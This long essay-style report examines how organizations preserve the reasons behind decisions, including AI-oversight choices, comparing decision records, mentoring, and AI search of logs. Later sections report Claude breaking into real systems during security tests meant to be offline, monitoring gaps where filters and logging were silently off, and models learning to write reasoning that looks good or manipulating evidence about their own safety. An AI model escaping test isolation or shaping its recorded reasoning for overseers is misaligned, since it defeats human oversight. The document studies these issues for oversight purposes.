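Galan started with 3,182 articles and kept the 91 that dealt explicitly with knowledge loss from turnover. A study that found people leaving without any loss of knowledge would be less likely to use the search terms, so the review probably overstates how often harm occurs. Of the studies kept, 48 were qualitative, 24 quantitative and 19 mixed. Most of the qualitative studies were case studies, and only one of these followed its subject over time. More than half of the quantitative studies relied on surveys. The main outcomes were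 performance, innovation, morale and the like, and did not include whether anyone could still explain a past decision.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. A yard normally gets faster as it gains experience, and they tested whether the benefit of old experience faded. They found that it did, but neither hiring nor departures contributed significantly to the result when added to the model. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, later rebuilt the data from sources in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting, so there may have been less loss to explain.

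This suggests that much of a yard's knowledge is in its routines, tools and layout, rather than mainly in people's heads. It also agrees with Galan's finding that standardized work suffers less. But a yard that builds the same ship again soon discovers its mistakes, whereas a team that exempts an agent from a safeguard may not discover for years that it was wrong, and may never build anything that would test the decision.

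Few studies compare personal methods with technical ones. Levallet and Chan (2018), in *Organizational knowledge retention and knowledge loss*, examined how two parts of the Canadian federal public service kept the knowledge of experts who move around, and checked the findings at a third agency. They distinguished three kinds of knowledge: what an expert could write down, what an expert does without thinking, and what the organization holds collectively in documents or shared habits. The agencies lost knowledge where they had no social means of turning one expert's knowledge into shared knowledge. They also lost knowledge they had stored, because they had no process for finding and using it again.

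That result suggests that records depend on people to create and retrieve them, but also that knowledge in one expert's head isn't safe, so it doesn't clearly favor either approach. Galan found that studies of the two approaches contradict each other on which works better. *Understanding and managing knowledge loss*, an exploratory study, warns that relying solely on databases and standard procedures could itself lead to loss. Standard procedures are routines, so the warning also applies to the part of this view that relies on routines.

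Galan also describes Haesli and Boxall's proposal that firms with high turnover in stable markets rely on documents, and that firms with low turnover in fast-moving technical markets rely on personal contact. AI developers work in a fast-moving technical field, so personal contact suits the kind of knowledge they have. But some of them lose a third of new hires within two years, and so lack the stable staff that personal contact requires.

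### How governments remember through stories

Civil servants also have to remember why a policy exists after ministers and officials have moved on. *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) is based on 40 interviews about four policies: zero-carbon homes in the United Kingdom, cooperation between justice agencies in New Zealand, a family violence plan in Tasmania, and the compulsory installation of smart electricity meters in Victoria, Australia.

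They contrast "static" memory, which sits in files, with "dynamic" memory, which people maintain by discussing and reinterpreting the past. Several officials had good files and didn't use them. In Tasmania, team members realized afterward that a checklist from an earlier bushfire task force would have helped, but nobody had looked at it. A Victorian official said that anyone who wanted the records of the meter program could have them, but wondered who was left to have a "full and frank discussion" with about what had happened.

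The personal methods worked better. The Tasmanian team brought officials from different agencies into one office for two days a week, so anyone with a question for the police could walk over and ask their representative. One official praised the mixture of newcomers and "old hands", because the newcomers weren't held back by what had failed before. New Zealand's justice agencies wrote everything down, yet new arrivals still learned the work partly by watching others. A manager there trusted processes that "outlive given personalities", provided the staff didn't all change at once.

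*Institutional Memory as Storytelling* (Corbett and colleagues, 2020) argues that an organization has several memories. Officials, companies and campaigners tell different stories about the same policy, and as new facts come in, people change their minds about whether it succeeded. The book defends this as both an accurate description of how governments remember and a good way for them to do it. For AI oversight, it would mean asking the analyst, the agent's developer and the team whose work the alerts interrupted why the alerts are off, and expecting three different accounts.

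The interviews are good evidence of how officials recall the past, but the researchers didn't measure whether teams with livelier stories made better decisions. Some of the knowledge also left government when the body that ran the zero-carbon program closed. Its managing director founded a company with several of the same senior staff and carried on much of the work, so the knowledge survived, but a civil servant who wanted it would have had to know whom to contact.

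### Bad memories, flattering stories and unexplained rules

People misremember, and retelling makes it worse. If each handover has an 80% chance of preserving a given detail, the chance that it survives three handovers is about 51%. Corbett and colleagues concede that stories can be lost just as files can. One of their British interviewees, from an industry body, said the lessons were still "all fresh in our brains", so nobody saw a need to write them down.

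Defenders can answer that people check one another. A successor who hears three colleagues remember an incident differently knows that something needs checking, but would get no such warning from a single mistaken note. People can also check their memories against documents. A Tasmanian official described learning about the policy from colleagues and from records of past meetings. This is a good answer, but it depends on somebody keeping the records.

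A story also tends to favor whoever tells it. The product manager launched the customer-service agent on the ground that it could refund at most $50. If an attacker later tricks it into making 10,000 such refunds, the manager may sincerely recall having had doubts all along. Corbett and colleagues acknowledge that people with a vested interest can keep a bad story in circulation, and cite the British government's dossier on Iraqi weapons as a misleading one. They suggest that listeners can test whether a story is plausible, but call for more research on what happens when someone challenges it. Plausibility is a weak test, because "we judged the risk to be small" sounds more plausible than "the launch was on Thursday and nobody objected" even when the second is true.

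Having several people give the account helps here too, provided they have different interests. A written record can be just as self-serving, but its author has to write it before knowing how things turn out. Shelley lists this as an advantage of DRed, which prevents people from revising an account with hindsight.

Routines have a different weakness: people can't challenge a rule properly if they don't know the reason for it. A new manager might want to raise the limit in the rule about messages to more than 50 customers to 500. That may be fine if the rule was meant to prevent embarrassment, but it may not be if the rule came from a legal limit on marketing. A manager who doesn't know the reason can only follow the rule or risk changing it.

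One way to learn whether a rule is needed is to drop it for a while and see what happens. That works if the rule prevents a weekly nuisance, but if it prevents something that happens once in three years, a six-month trial will probably go well whether or not the rule is needed. It's better to teach the reason along with the routine, so that whoever trains a newcomer on the approval step also explains the incident behind it. Corbett and colleagues propose something similar for documents in a shorter account of their work, where they imagine a bank of documents, like Wikipedia, that people constantly update and reinterpret as they work on a problem.

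All of this takes time, and organizations often don't give it any. For *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, Lee (2024) interviewed 26 civilian employees from eight Air Force organizations to learn why they tolerated losing knowledge despite official policies against it. The study found that other tasks came first, nobody was accountable for the loss, leaders concentrated on near-term goals, and staff relied on undocumented processes. Grudin's objection to decision records also applies to mentoring, though mentors probably get some thanks and have a more capable colleague within months.

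### Which oversight decisions suit this approach

The view is strongest for judgments about ambiguous agent behavior, as in the case of the agent that copied a file from a backup. Reviewers face cases like this every week, so they stay in practice, and newcomers can watch, try judging cases themselves and get corrections. The reasons also depend on comparisons between cases that are hard to write down in advance. The skill may still not last as well as a weapons designer's, because a reviewer who has spent a year learning how one agent behaves may have to relearn some of it when the company switches to a new model.

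It is less clear whether people or documents should preserve the reasons for thresholds and accepted risks. Choosing 80 as the score that wakes someone up may have taken a feel for the monitor's mistakes, which a colleague could teach, but somebody can write down how many false alarms occur at 70 and at 80. With an accepted risk, the person who knows most about the decision often has the most to lose from an honest account of it.

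The view is weakest for exemptions that nobody revisits. The agent that runs outside the sandbox needs no attention as long as it works, so nobody has a reason to mention it, including a mentor going through this week's alerts. The reason for its exemption, that it needs to reach a license server, also takes only one line to write and no special judgment to understand. If the company later retires that server, the exemption will stay in place unless someone remembers that the two are connected.

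## The case for logging everything and letting AI recover the reasons

A log can preserve the history of the agent outside the sandbox even if nobody remembers the agent. If an engineer set up the exemption in a chat with a coding agent, a saved copy might still contain the line "it has to reach the license server" long after the engineer has left. People who hold the third view want organizations to save such material automatically and let an AI search it when somebody asks a question.

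This approach reduces two obstacles that the other views face. One is Grudin's objection that the writer does the work and a stranger gets the benefit. If software captures everything, the analyst writes nothing extra, and most of the work happens only when somebody asks a question. The other obstacle is finding the record later. The Tasmanian officials had a useful checklist on file and never opened it, but an AI can search thousands of files that a busy newcomer would ignore.

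People can also use a log to answer questions that nobody foresaw. The analyst's note about credentials.txt would cover only that file, whereas a full record of the morning's work might show that the analyst opened the file next to it and found real passwords. And people write down more of their reasons than they used to, because they now give agents written instructions. An engineer who once changed a setting without writing anything down may now type a sentence telling an agent what to change and why.

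Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar plan for the company's own work, an "eyes on everything" state in which Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyze them. The purpose is to catch security threats and worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. The same logs could also help explain old decisions, though that isn't part of the plan.

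### From a recorded session to an answer

The most complete proposal for software teams is Rekal, a tool that Guo (2026) built and tested in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*. It stores conversations between engineers and coding agents alongside the resulting code changes. In Guo's example, an engineer and an agent are working on a program that sends notifications to other systems and retries failed deliveries. The engineer interrupts to object to retrying after a fixed delay, because a system that has just recovered from a failure would receive many retries at once. The agent switches to delays that grow longer and vary at random.

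1. **Capture.** When the engineer commits the change, Rekal reads the conversation, removes duplicates and secrets such as passwords, and adds the rest to a ledger that only grows.
2. **Tagging.** Rekal labels the interruption as human steering. Later searches give extra weight to passages with this label, since they are where a person overruled the agent.
3. **Linking.** The ledger entry points to the commit. Rekal doesn't copy the changed code, because git already has it.
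4. **Routing.** On Friday somebody asks why the team chose growing delays instead of a delivery queue. Rekal's instructions tell an agent to treat this as a "why" question. It would handle a request to find a particular session, or to explain how the whole system works, in a different way.
5. **Gathering.** The agent collects remarks from every session that bear on the choice. It searches for the options by name and for words that tend to accompany reasons, such as "because", "instead of" and "rejected".
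6. **Answering.** A language model assembles the remarks into an account of the original design, the rejected alternatives, the constraint that forced the change and the final reason. Each claim cites the remark and the commit it came from.

The fifth step distinguishes this from ordinary search. A team may reject one option in March, discover a constraint in April and settle the matter in June, so no single conversation contains the whole reason. Readers can check the answer by following the citations.

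This design can lose the reasons for rejecting an option. Rekal shares a session with the team only if its commit reaches the main version of the code, so that colleagues have reviewed whatever enters the shared memory. If an engineer spends two days on an approach and abandons it, the session that explains why it failed isn't shared. An alternative that comes up during successful work, like the fixed delay in Guo's example, is still shared.

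Like Lore, Rekal depends on commits. The analyst who switched off the credentials.txt alert did it in a monitoring program, with no commit and no agent to talk to. To cover that decision, a company would have to capture the monitoring program, the team's chat and probably its meetings too.

### How well Rekal answered "why"

Guo tested Rekal on two collections of recorded work, one from documentation and one from a software system of about 50,000 lines. Each test used 15 real questions from developers. A separate AI judge, which didn't know which method had produced the material, scored it 1 if it was sufficient to answer the question, ½ if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient.

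| Material supplied | Documentation: all questions | Documentation: "why" | Software: all questions | Software: "why" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching past sessions | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Overview of the project's structure | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Account assembled from many sessions | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Guo's summary highlights the 0.83, but that score covers all kinds of question. The assembled account was designed for "why" questions, yet on those about the software system it scored 0.50, while the overview scored 1.00. The averages for that system are consistent only with three "why" questions, so one different answer would have changed a score substantially. Guo warns that the samples are too small to rank the methods.

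An AI writes the overview from the project's folders and existing documents, without reading any conversations. A likely explanation for the overview's perfect score is that somebody had already written the reasons in those documents. If so, the result supports the first view at least as much as the third.

The method did best when developers asked why the software system ran its jobs in batches on one engine instead of using a managed service. The reason wasn't in the code or the three best-matching sessions, and a search with four terms found too little. But when the agent gathered 30 relevant remarks, about 2,100 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), the judge rated the resulting account sufficient. The agent needed little text to answer a question that might otherwise have taken a newcomer days. This is only one case, though, and a false account could also be rated sufficient, because the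 rating measures only whether the account answers the question.

### Reasons scattered across a project's discussions

A team that doesn't record its conversations with agents may still have written down many of its reasons elsewhere. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 commits in five open-source Java projects. They read each commit message together with the related bug reports, code reviews and pull requests (proposals to add a change to the main code). Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need for the change and the alternatives to it appeared more often in bug reports and pull requests.

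In one case, the commit message recorded that the project was dropping support for ALPN, a feature that lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use, but not the reason. That was in code comments and two bug reports, which showed that the feature could crash programs on one version of Android and that the developers had considered several workarounds.

Sun and colleagues then built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to pick out and summarize sentences about the goal, the need and the alternatives. They used 13 commits to develop it and 50 to test it. Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. For a successor, extra sentences are a smaller problem than missing ones, because they are easier to discard than missing ones are to find. The evaluators still rated the summaries as accurate, and 12 programmers who used them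 on unfamiliar changes found them helpful.

However, the commits were easier than average because the researchers excluded very large changes and ones that mixed several purposes, partly to focus on changes whose reasons were likely to be present. Open-source developers also often work far apart and argue in writing, while a team that shares an office may settle the same argument in person without recording it.

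### Drafting records from meetings

Recording meetings would capture some of those spoken arguments. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) built a tool that turns a meeting transcript into draft architecture decision records. It translates the transcript into English if necessary and has a language model list the decisions. A second step checks the list for duplicates, omissions and trivial items, and sends it back for revision. The tool then searches older records and the web for related material, and writes up each decision under the usual headings.

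The researchers tested GADR on transcripts of five real meetings, four of student teams and one of senior researchers, running it three times on each. Its results were more stable than those from a single instruction to a language model, with or without examples. Without examples, the model sometimes merged unrelated decisions or treated a passing comment as a decision. GADR captured most of the main decisions that four senior architects separately identified in the transcripts. Fifteen students evaluated its drafts and found them clear and useful.

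But one draft contained a requirement that nobody at the meeting had stated. A student team was designing an online game, and the draft required the network to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Da Silva and Gama traced the figures to a record from an unrelated project, which the tool had looked up because it seemed similar.

The error came from a useful feature. Students often don't explain their trade-offs, and da Silva and Gama think a draft with fuller explanations teaches them something. But when the goal is to preserve the original reasons, such additions are harmful even if they are sensible. Suppose a team picks 80 as its alert threshold because 80 felt about right. If a tool adds a paragraph on balancing false alarms against missed incidents, a successor will think the number rests on an analysis that nobody did.

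The same problem affects how we should interpret tests of drafting in general. Gupta and colleagues gave language models different amounts of a project's earlier decision records and asked them to write the next one. The drafts were closer to what people had written when the models could see a few recent records. These drafts are a more useful starting point, but a model that has learned a team's habits can also guess the team's reasons more convincingly.

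### Checking whether a decision still holds in practice

AI can also compare a recorded decision with what a system now does. Su and colleagues had language models look for breaches of the decisions in 980 ADR files. One model screened each case and three others checked its reasoning. The models did well on explicit decisions that a reader can check in the code, such as a choice of database, but worse on those that depend on how the software is deployed or on knowledge held in the organization.

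Many oversight decisions belong to the harder group. A settings file may show a rule that no agent may delete customer files. But if one agent may run outside the sandbox only while it needs the license server, that rule depends on facts about the server that the file may not mention. This use of AI also needs a written decision to check against, so it makes records more valuable rather than replacing them.

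### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic tried using AI on a much larger body of internal material. Its *Risk Report* (2026), part of a regular series on the risks from its models, includes a review of about two pages by Claude, the company's AI model. The review covers the report's section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

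As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew, or hid too much from the public. The model took 24 minutes. It began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it called the section candid and largely faithful. It then made three criticisms:

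- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because it relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had repeatedly failed.
- Some of the tests used to evaluate the models had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had removed from the public version an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published a less detailed account.

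Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, and it published the report without doing so.

The review also recovered part of a rationale. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", and Claude reported that senior people had argued on both sides. Someone who joins Anthropic in 2028 and finds only the word "low" might assume that everybody agreed. If they also read the review, they would learn of the dispute and have a good reason to look for the arguments.

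Some of this did not require access to private messages. In his long commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Claude cites other parts of the same report when raising its concern about training data. One part describes filters that had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. A careful outsider could have made that connection. The removed incident and the internal dispute are better evidence of what access adds.

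The quality of the review is hard to judge because nobody has published a list of what it should have found. Finding three criticisms in 24 minutes is impressive if there were four to find, but much less so if there were thirty. Outside reviewers provide only a partial comparison. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the same section for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They were more independent than Claude but had far less access, since they worked only from the report itself.

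Outsiders can have both. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was challenging a conclusion, whereas Claude mostly questioned how fully the draft presented the evidence. Anthropic could redact both of METR's reviews, so it had some control over each.

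### Reasons that never reached a log

No search will find the analyst's reason for not moving credentials.txt, because the analyst never wrote it down. Guo found the same problem in Rekal, where every failure except routing errors came from a reason that nobody had put into words. Guo considers this a bigger limit than search quality.

Supporters can reply that software could get people to say more. An agent could ask "Why not the other folder?" when an engineer overrules it. Like the one-question prompt for closed alerts, this would probably work, but somebody would again have to spend time explaining, which takes away part of the main appeal of logging everything.

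Other reasons are logged but later lost. Conversations with coding agents often disappear when the session ends, which is why Guo wants to save them with each commit. A company may also delete old messages to protect privacy or limit what opponents can demand in a lawsuit. If the company keeps chats for only one year, no AI can use them to explain a decision made five years ago.

Even careful protection of secrets can remove the evidence. Rekal rightly deletes passwords before it stores a conversation. But if the analyst had pasted the contents of credentials.txt into a chat to show a colleague that the passwords were obviously fake, the stored version would include the claim that they were fake but not the passwords that proved it.

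One compromise is to have AI extract the reasons from the full log and then keep only the extract. That protects privacy better, but the AI has to decide what matters before anyone has asked a question. The extract is in effect a decision record written by AI, and somebody should check it while the people involved can still correct it.

Saving everything also changes what people are willing to write. A product manager who knows that a searchable log will keep every doubt about the customer-service agent may raise those doubts by phone instead. Limiting who may search the logs and for what purpose might reassure some staff, but probably not those who worry about the logs being used in court.

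### When the log has a hole or the search misses something

A company can also believe that it is logging something when it isn't. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on conversations from the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the usual logging, so none of this traffic reached the people and programs that normally review it.

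Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and used another Claude model, Sonnet 5, to read every message from a person. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. No team of people could have read all 133 million exchanges, so this is strong evidence for keeping raw material and letting AI search it.

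It is weaker evidence that AI can recover reasons. The flag was an exemption from a safeguard, much like the one for the agent outside the sandbox. The contractors' messages could show what people did while the exemption was in force, but not why an engineer had applied an internal flag to outside traffic or whether anyone had considered the consequences. Any record of those things is in a different log.

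An AI search can also miss material that is in the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, scanned about 141,000 of them and reported three incidents in July. The agent had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

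Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company could correct its mistake only because it still had the transcripts, which supports the case for logging. But people found the gap by chance, while doing another job. If a successor asks an AI why an exemption exists and is told that no reason was recorded, the successor should treat that answer as the result of one search.

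### Fluent answers and interested parties

A wrong reconstruction may be harder to notice than a missing one. If the new analyst asks why the alert is off, a language model could reply that the file contains only test data and that the alerts were distracting the team. That answer is true in this case, but a model could have guessed it from the file's location and the number of alerts, without finding any record of the previous analyst's reasoning. The same answer would sound just as convincing if the passwords were real.

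Citations are the main defense. da Silva and Gama could trace the invented user figures because they could inspect what the tool had looked up. But a genuine citation can still fail to support the claim. Letting a tool decline to answer also helps. When Guo added past sessions to a good overview of the software system without checking whether the sessions were relevant, the judge's score fell from 0.63 to 0.29. A filter that held back doubtful sessions raised the score to 0.50, mainly by blocking 11 of the 12 sessions.

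The risk of bias is greater when the decision concerns AI. If a Claude model explains why Anthropic relaxed a restriction on Claude, both the model and the company have an interest in the answer. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes one attempt to measure such bias. Testers told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether the models then rated it more favorably. Haiku 4.5, an older model, showed a measurable bias, but Mythos Preview's was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring about one simple kind of favoritism, but it doesn't cover a model that shares its developer's assumptions or has reason to expect consequences from its answer.

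Claude's criticisms of the risk report are also some evidence against crude bias, since publishing them must have been uncomfortable for Anthropic. But the company chose the reviewer, the question and what to publish. A deeper problem is that AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, developers consider whether this has happened.

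An agent's recorded reasoning needs similar caution. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found it had accidentally let the reward process see models' private reasoning during part of their training, including in about 5% of the relevant episodes for Mythos Preview. This exposure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. If an agent recommended an exemption, the reasons in its log may be the ones it learned to present.

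An organization can reduce these problems by using a model from another developer, having people check a sample of answers against the sources, and storing logs where the agents under oversight can't edit them. The other developer's model may still have the same blind spots, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

### A test that would separate recovery from invention

None of these studies shows how often an AI's answer matches the reason people really had. Guo's judge rated whether material was sufficient. Sun and colleagues compared summaries with reference summaries of the written discussions, which contain only the reasons people wrote down. Da Silva and Gama came closest because the students had made the decisions themselves, but people may too easily accept a sensible account of their own thinking.

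In a better test, the person responsible for each of 100 oversight decisions would write a short private note when making the decision, giving the real reason and the rejected options. Researchers would keep these notes from the AI. A year later, the AI would explain each decision from the ordinary logs, and judges would compare its explanations with the notes.

The results would be much more informative if researchers also removed every trace of the reason from the logs for 40 of the 100 decisions, chosen at random. For those 40, the right answer is that the logs don't contain the reason. If the AI gave confident explanations for 90 of the 100 decisions, at least 30 of those explanations would have no evidence behind them, even if some turned out to be correct.

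Researchers would also ask a second copy of the AI to guess the reasons from the decisions alone. If it matched the notes 50% of the time and the copy with logs matched them 55% of the time, the logs would be adding very little. The AI could guess common reasons without logs, such as that a team switched off an alert because it was noisy. The test should therefore include plenty of decisions with unusual reasons, such as running an agent outside the sandbox because of a license server.

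## Do successors look for reasons, and do the records answer them?

Writing reasons down, teaching them to newcomers and recovering them with AI are useful only if somebody later wants to know them. Suppose the analyst wrote a decision record about credentials.txt and nobody has opened the record in two years. The new analyst may never have wondered why the alert is off. She may have wondered but not known the record existed. Or she may have read another of her predecessor's records, found it didn't answer her question, and stopped checking them.

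These are failures of demand, access and content. If nobody wants the reasons, better access and content won't help, and Grudin's objection becomes much stronger.

### How often people ask why

The main evidence for low demand for reasons comes from a 1993 study by Herbsleb and Kuwana, who coded the questions software designers asked one another in 38 sets of meeting minutes and three videotaped meetings. Only about 6% of the things designers asked about drew a "why" question. The designers were much more likely to ask what the software was supposed to do.

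If successors behave the same way, few of them will ever open a decision record. But successors may behave differently, because the people in those meetings were still designing the software. Many had probably been present for the group's earlier decisions and already knew the reasons, and there were few old decisions to ask about. Someone who takes over three years later inherits a finished system and many decisions that other people made.

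A small share of questions can also matter a great deal. A new analyst might ask 50 questions in her first week, with only three beginning with "why". If one of those is why an agent runs outside the sandbox, the answer could matter more than the other 49. Some questions also ask for reasons without using the word "why". An analyst who asks "What would break if I moved this file?" wants to know about the rejected option, but a count of "why" questions could miss her question.

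Kuffner and Ullman (1990) studied a situation closer to a handover. They gave three professional mechanical engineers the blueprints and specifications for someone else's finished design and asked them to change it. Two worked on a machine that dips aluminum plates into a chemical bath, and the third worked on a plastic case for three small batteries. An examiner who knew the designs sat with them and answered questions. The researchers counted 372 questions and guesses, of which 11% were about purpose, such as why the design used two-inch tubing.

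The first engineer did a warm-up exercise without help. During the other two engineers' warm-ups, the examiner volunteered useful information about the design, which showed them what they could learn by asking.

| | First engineer | Second engineer | Third engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and guesses | 202 | 98 | 72 |
| Share about purpose | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| Settled from drawings or specifications | 17% | 10% | 3% |
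| Settled by the examiner | 23% | 54% | 81% |
| Never settled | 60% | 36% | 15% |

The second and third engineers relied on the examiner much more and left far fewer points unsettled. They also asked or guessed about purpose proportionally more often. This is only suggestive, because each column covers one engineer and the third worked on a different design. But it makes sense that people ask more questions once they have seen that someone can answer. If so, a team whose members have never had a useful answer will look as though it doesn't care about reasons.

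The first engineer mostly guessed. Across all three engineers, Kuffner and Ullman could check 154 guesses, including those phrased as yes-or-no questions, and 39 of them, about a quarter, were wrong. Few of the questions and guesses concerned purpose, so the error rate for guesses about reasons could be higher or lower. Still, the result suggests one way that low demand for reasons can be dangerous. If the new analyst assumes that the alert is off because nothing on a test server matters, she already has an explanation and won't look for the real one.

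Garcia, Howard and Stefik (1994), in *Improving Design and Documentation by Using Partially Automated Synthesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Herbsleb and Kuwana. They interviewed and videotaped engineers who design heating and air-conditioning systems and people who use the engineers' documents. In one session an engineer had to explain a colleague's design from the documents alone, and in another a building owner's representative reviewed a design. They found that people frequently went to the documents for the reasons behind decisions. However, "frequently" should be treated with caution, because they taped only eight sessions and the finding helped to justify a documentation tool they were building.

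The two findings are compatible if demand for reasons depends on what people are doing. Someone inventing a design mostly needs to know what it has to do, while someone explaining or approving another person's design needs to know why it is that way. People who inherit oversight decisions will only occasionally have to explain or approve them. They need to know why one agent runs outside the sandbox, for example, when a security reviewer asks whether the exemption is still necessary or an engineer wants to move the agent back inside.

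### When the record doesn't contain the answer

Garcia and colleagues also found that the reasons people looked for were often missing. This is partly because experts leave out whatever seems obvious to them. For example, to work out how much space air ducts need, a designer has to decide how much air will flow through them and how fast. Both choices also affect how noisy the building will be. The designers usually assumed values without mentioning them, so even a complete recording of the conversation wouldn't have told a successor why the ducts were that size.

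People who couldn't find what they wanted in the documents either did without it or contacted the designers. After the designers leave, doing without may be the only option.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents* (Karsenty, 1996) reports the most direct test of whether records answer a successor's questions. Karsenty gave documents describing the solution to a mechanical engineering problem, and the reasons for it, to six designers from outside the project, who asked 168 questions. The documents answered 41%, but later accounts disagree about what the 41% is a share of.

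Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, take the figure as a share of all the designers' questions, which would mean that about 69 were answered and 99 were not. Their examples of answered questions concern the reasons for decisions and the possible choices, while their examples of unanswered ones concern the properties of interfaces and how the device carried out its functions. On this account, the documents did roughly what their authors intended, but the designers also needed an ordinary description of the device.

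In other accounts, the 41% is a share only of the questions about rationale. That would mean the documents left most of these questions unanswered, though answering them was their main purpose. Anyone who cites the figure should mention that it is unclear which questions it covers, because the two readings call for different remedies. If the first is right, the analyst's record should explain what the alert does and which programs use credentials.txt, as well as why the alert is off. If the second is right, the analyst needs to record more reasons. Either way, the designers asked about reasons, and many of their questions went unanswered.

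There are several ways for a reason to go missing. Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale: The Rationale and the Barriers*, follow a reason from the designer who has it to the designer who needs it, and sort the obstacles into four classes. Applied to credentials.txt, they would look like this:

- Cognitive. The analyst never thought of giving the testing agent its own copy of the file, so there is no reason to record for rejecting that idea.
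- Capture. The analyst considered moving the file but didn't write that down, either by oversight or on purpose.
- Retrieval. The analyst wrote it down, but the new analyst can't find it.
- Usage. The new analyst finds the record but can't apply it to the problem in front of her.

The first two are problems of content and the third is a problem of access. The cognitive barrier is the hardest to remove, because a successor may well ask about an option that nobody thought of at the time. Having people explain their decisions to colleagues helps record their reasons, but Horner and Atwood warn that it brings out only what matters to the problem at hand, which may not be what a later reader needs.

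Horner and Atwood also describe a fifth class, organizational limitations, which later accounts tend to leave out. This class matters because an analyst with no time to write will produce a poor record in any format. The classes come mainly from theories of design, so they make a good checklist but don't show which barrier stops the most people.

They observe that someone who enters a reason into a system usually never learns whether it helped anyone. A team could address this with little effort by messaging the analyst whenever a colleague opens one of the analyst's records, and asking the colleague whether it answered the question. The analyst would then find out what readers want while still in the job.

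### Twenty years of NASA's lessons database

NASA spent two decades trying to get managers to use a central store of past experience. It set up the Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992, soon moved it online, and told managers to consult it and add to it. One lesson came from engineers at a NASA center who tested the Landsat 7 satellite's solar array early and found problems that could have delayed the program. They advised others to test such moving parts early.

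In 1999 NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars, which raised concern that it was repeating old mistakes. Two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate. For its *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), GAO questioned all 192 of NASA's program and project managers and received 115 usable replies.

Twenty-seven percent of the managers hadn't known the database existed. But 45% said their program or project had searched it at least once in the past two years, while 22% said it hadn't and most of the rest didn't know. Only 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from it. Some of those who searched may have done so only because the rules required it.

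The managers' other answers suggest problems with both access to lessons and their content. Of the managers, 58% said NASA's systems seldom let them get the right lesson at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.

GAO's follow-up report, *NASA: Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002), gives some of the reasons. By then the database held over 900 lessons, and nobody checked whether existing entries were still current. Searches returned mostly irrelevant material, and one official said reviewing everything took about two weeks. Some teams reviewed the lessons anyway. One read every lesson and attached the relevant ones to its plans, and another sorted them all by technical field and had specialists review each group.

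Managers also told GAO that they were reluctant to write about their failures. One said that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up". This reluctance limits what any search can find. A lesson or a record of an accepted risk may be of little use to someone about to make the same mistake if it leaves out the embarrassing part.

The managers did want to learn from experience, but they preferred to learn from people directly. Their main sources were engineering reviews, project briefings and informal conversations with colleagues, which matches what Wallace said about engineers. When GAO asked how NASA could improve, their first choice was mentoring. However, these methods seldom spread lessons across NASA. Managers knew much more about lessons from their own programs than about those from other NASA centers.

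NASA accepted most of the criticism. It let staff submit lessons in more formats and set up an internal website that made the database easier to search. But it also relaxed its rules. Its 2002 and 2005 policies required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. From 2007, they had to record lessons only when the project closed, and the policy no longer explicitly required them to use the database.

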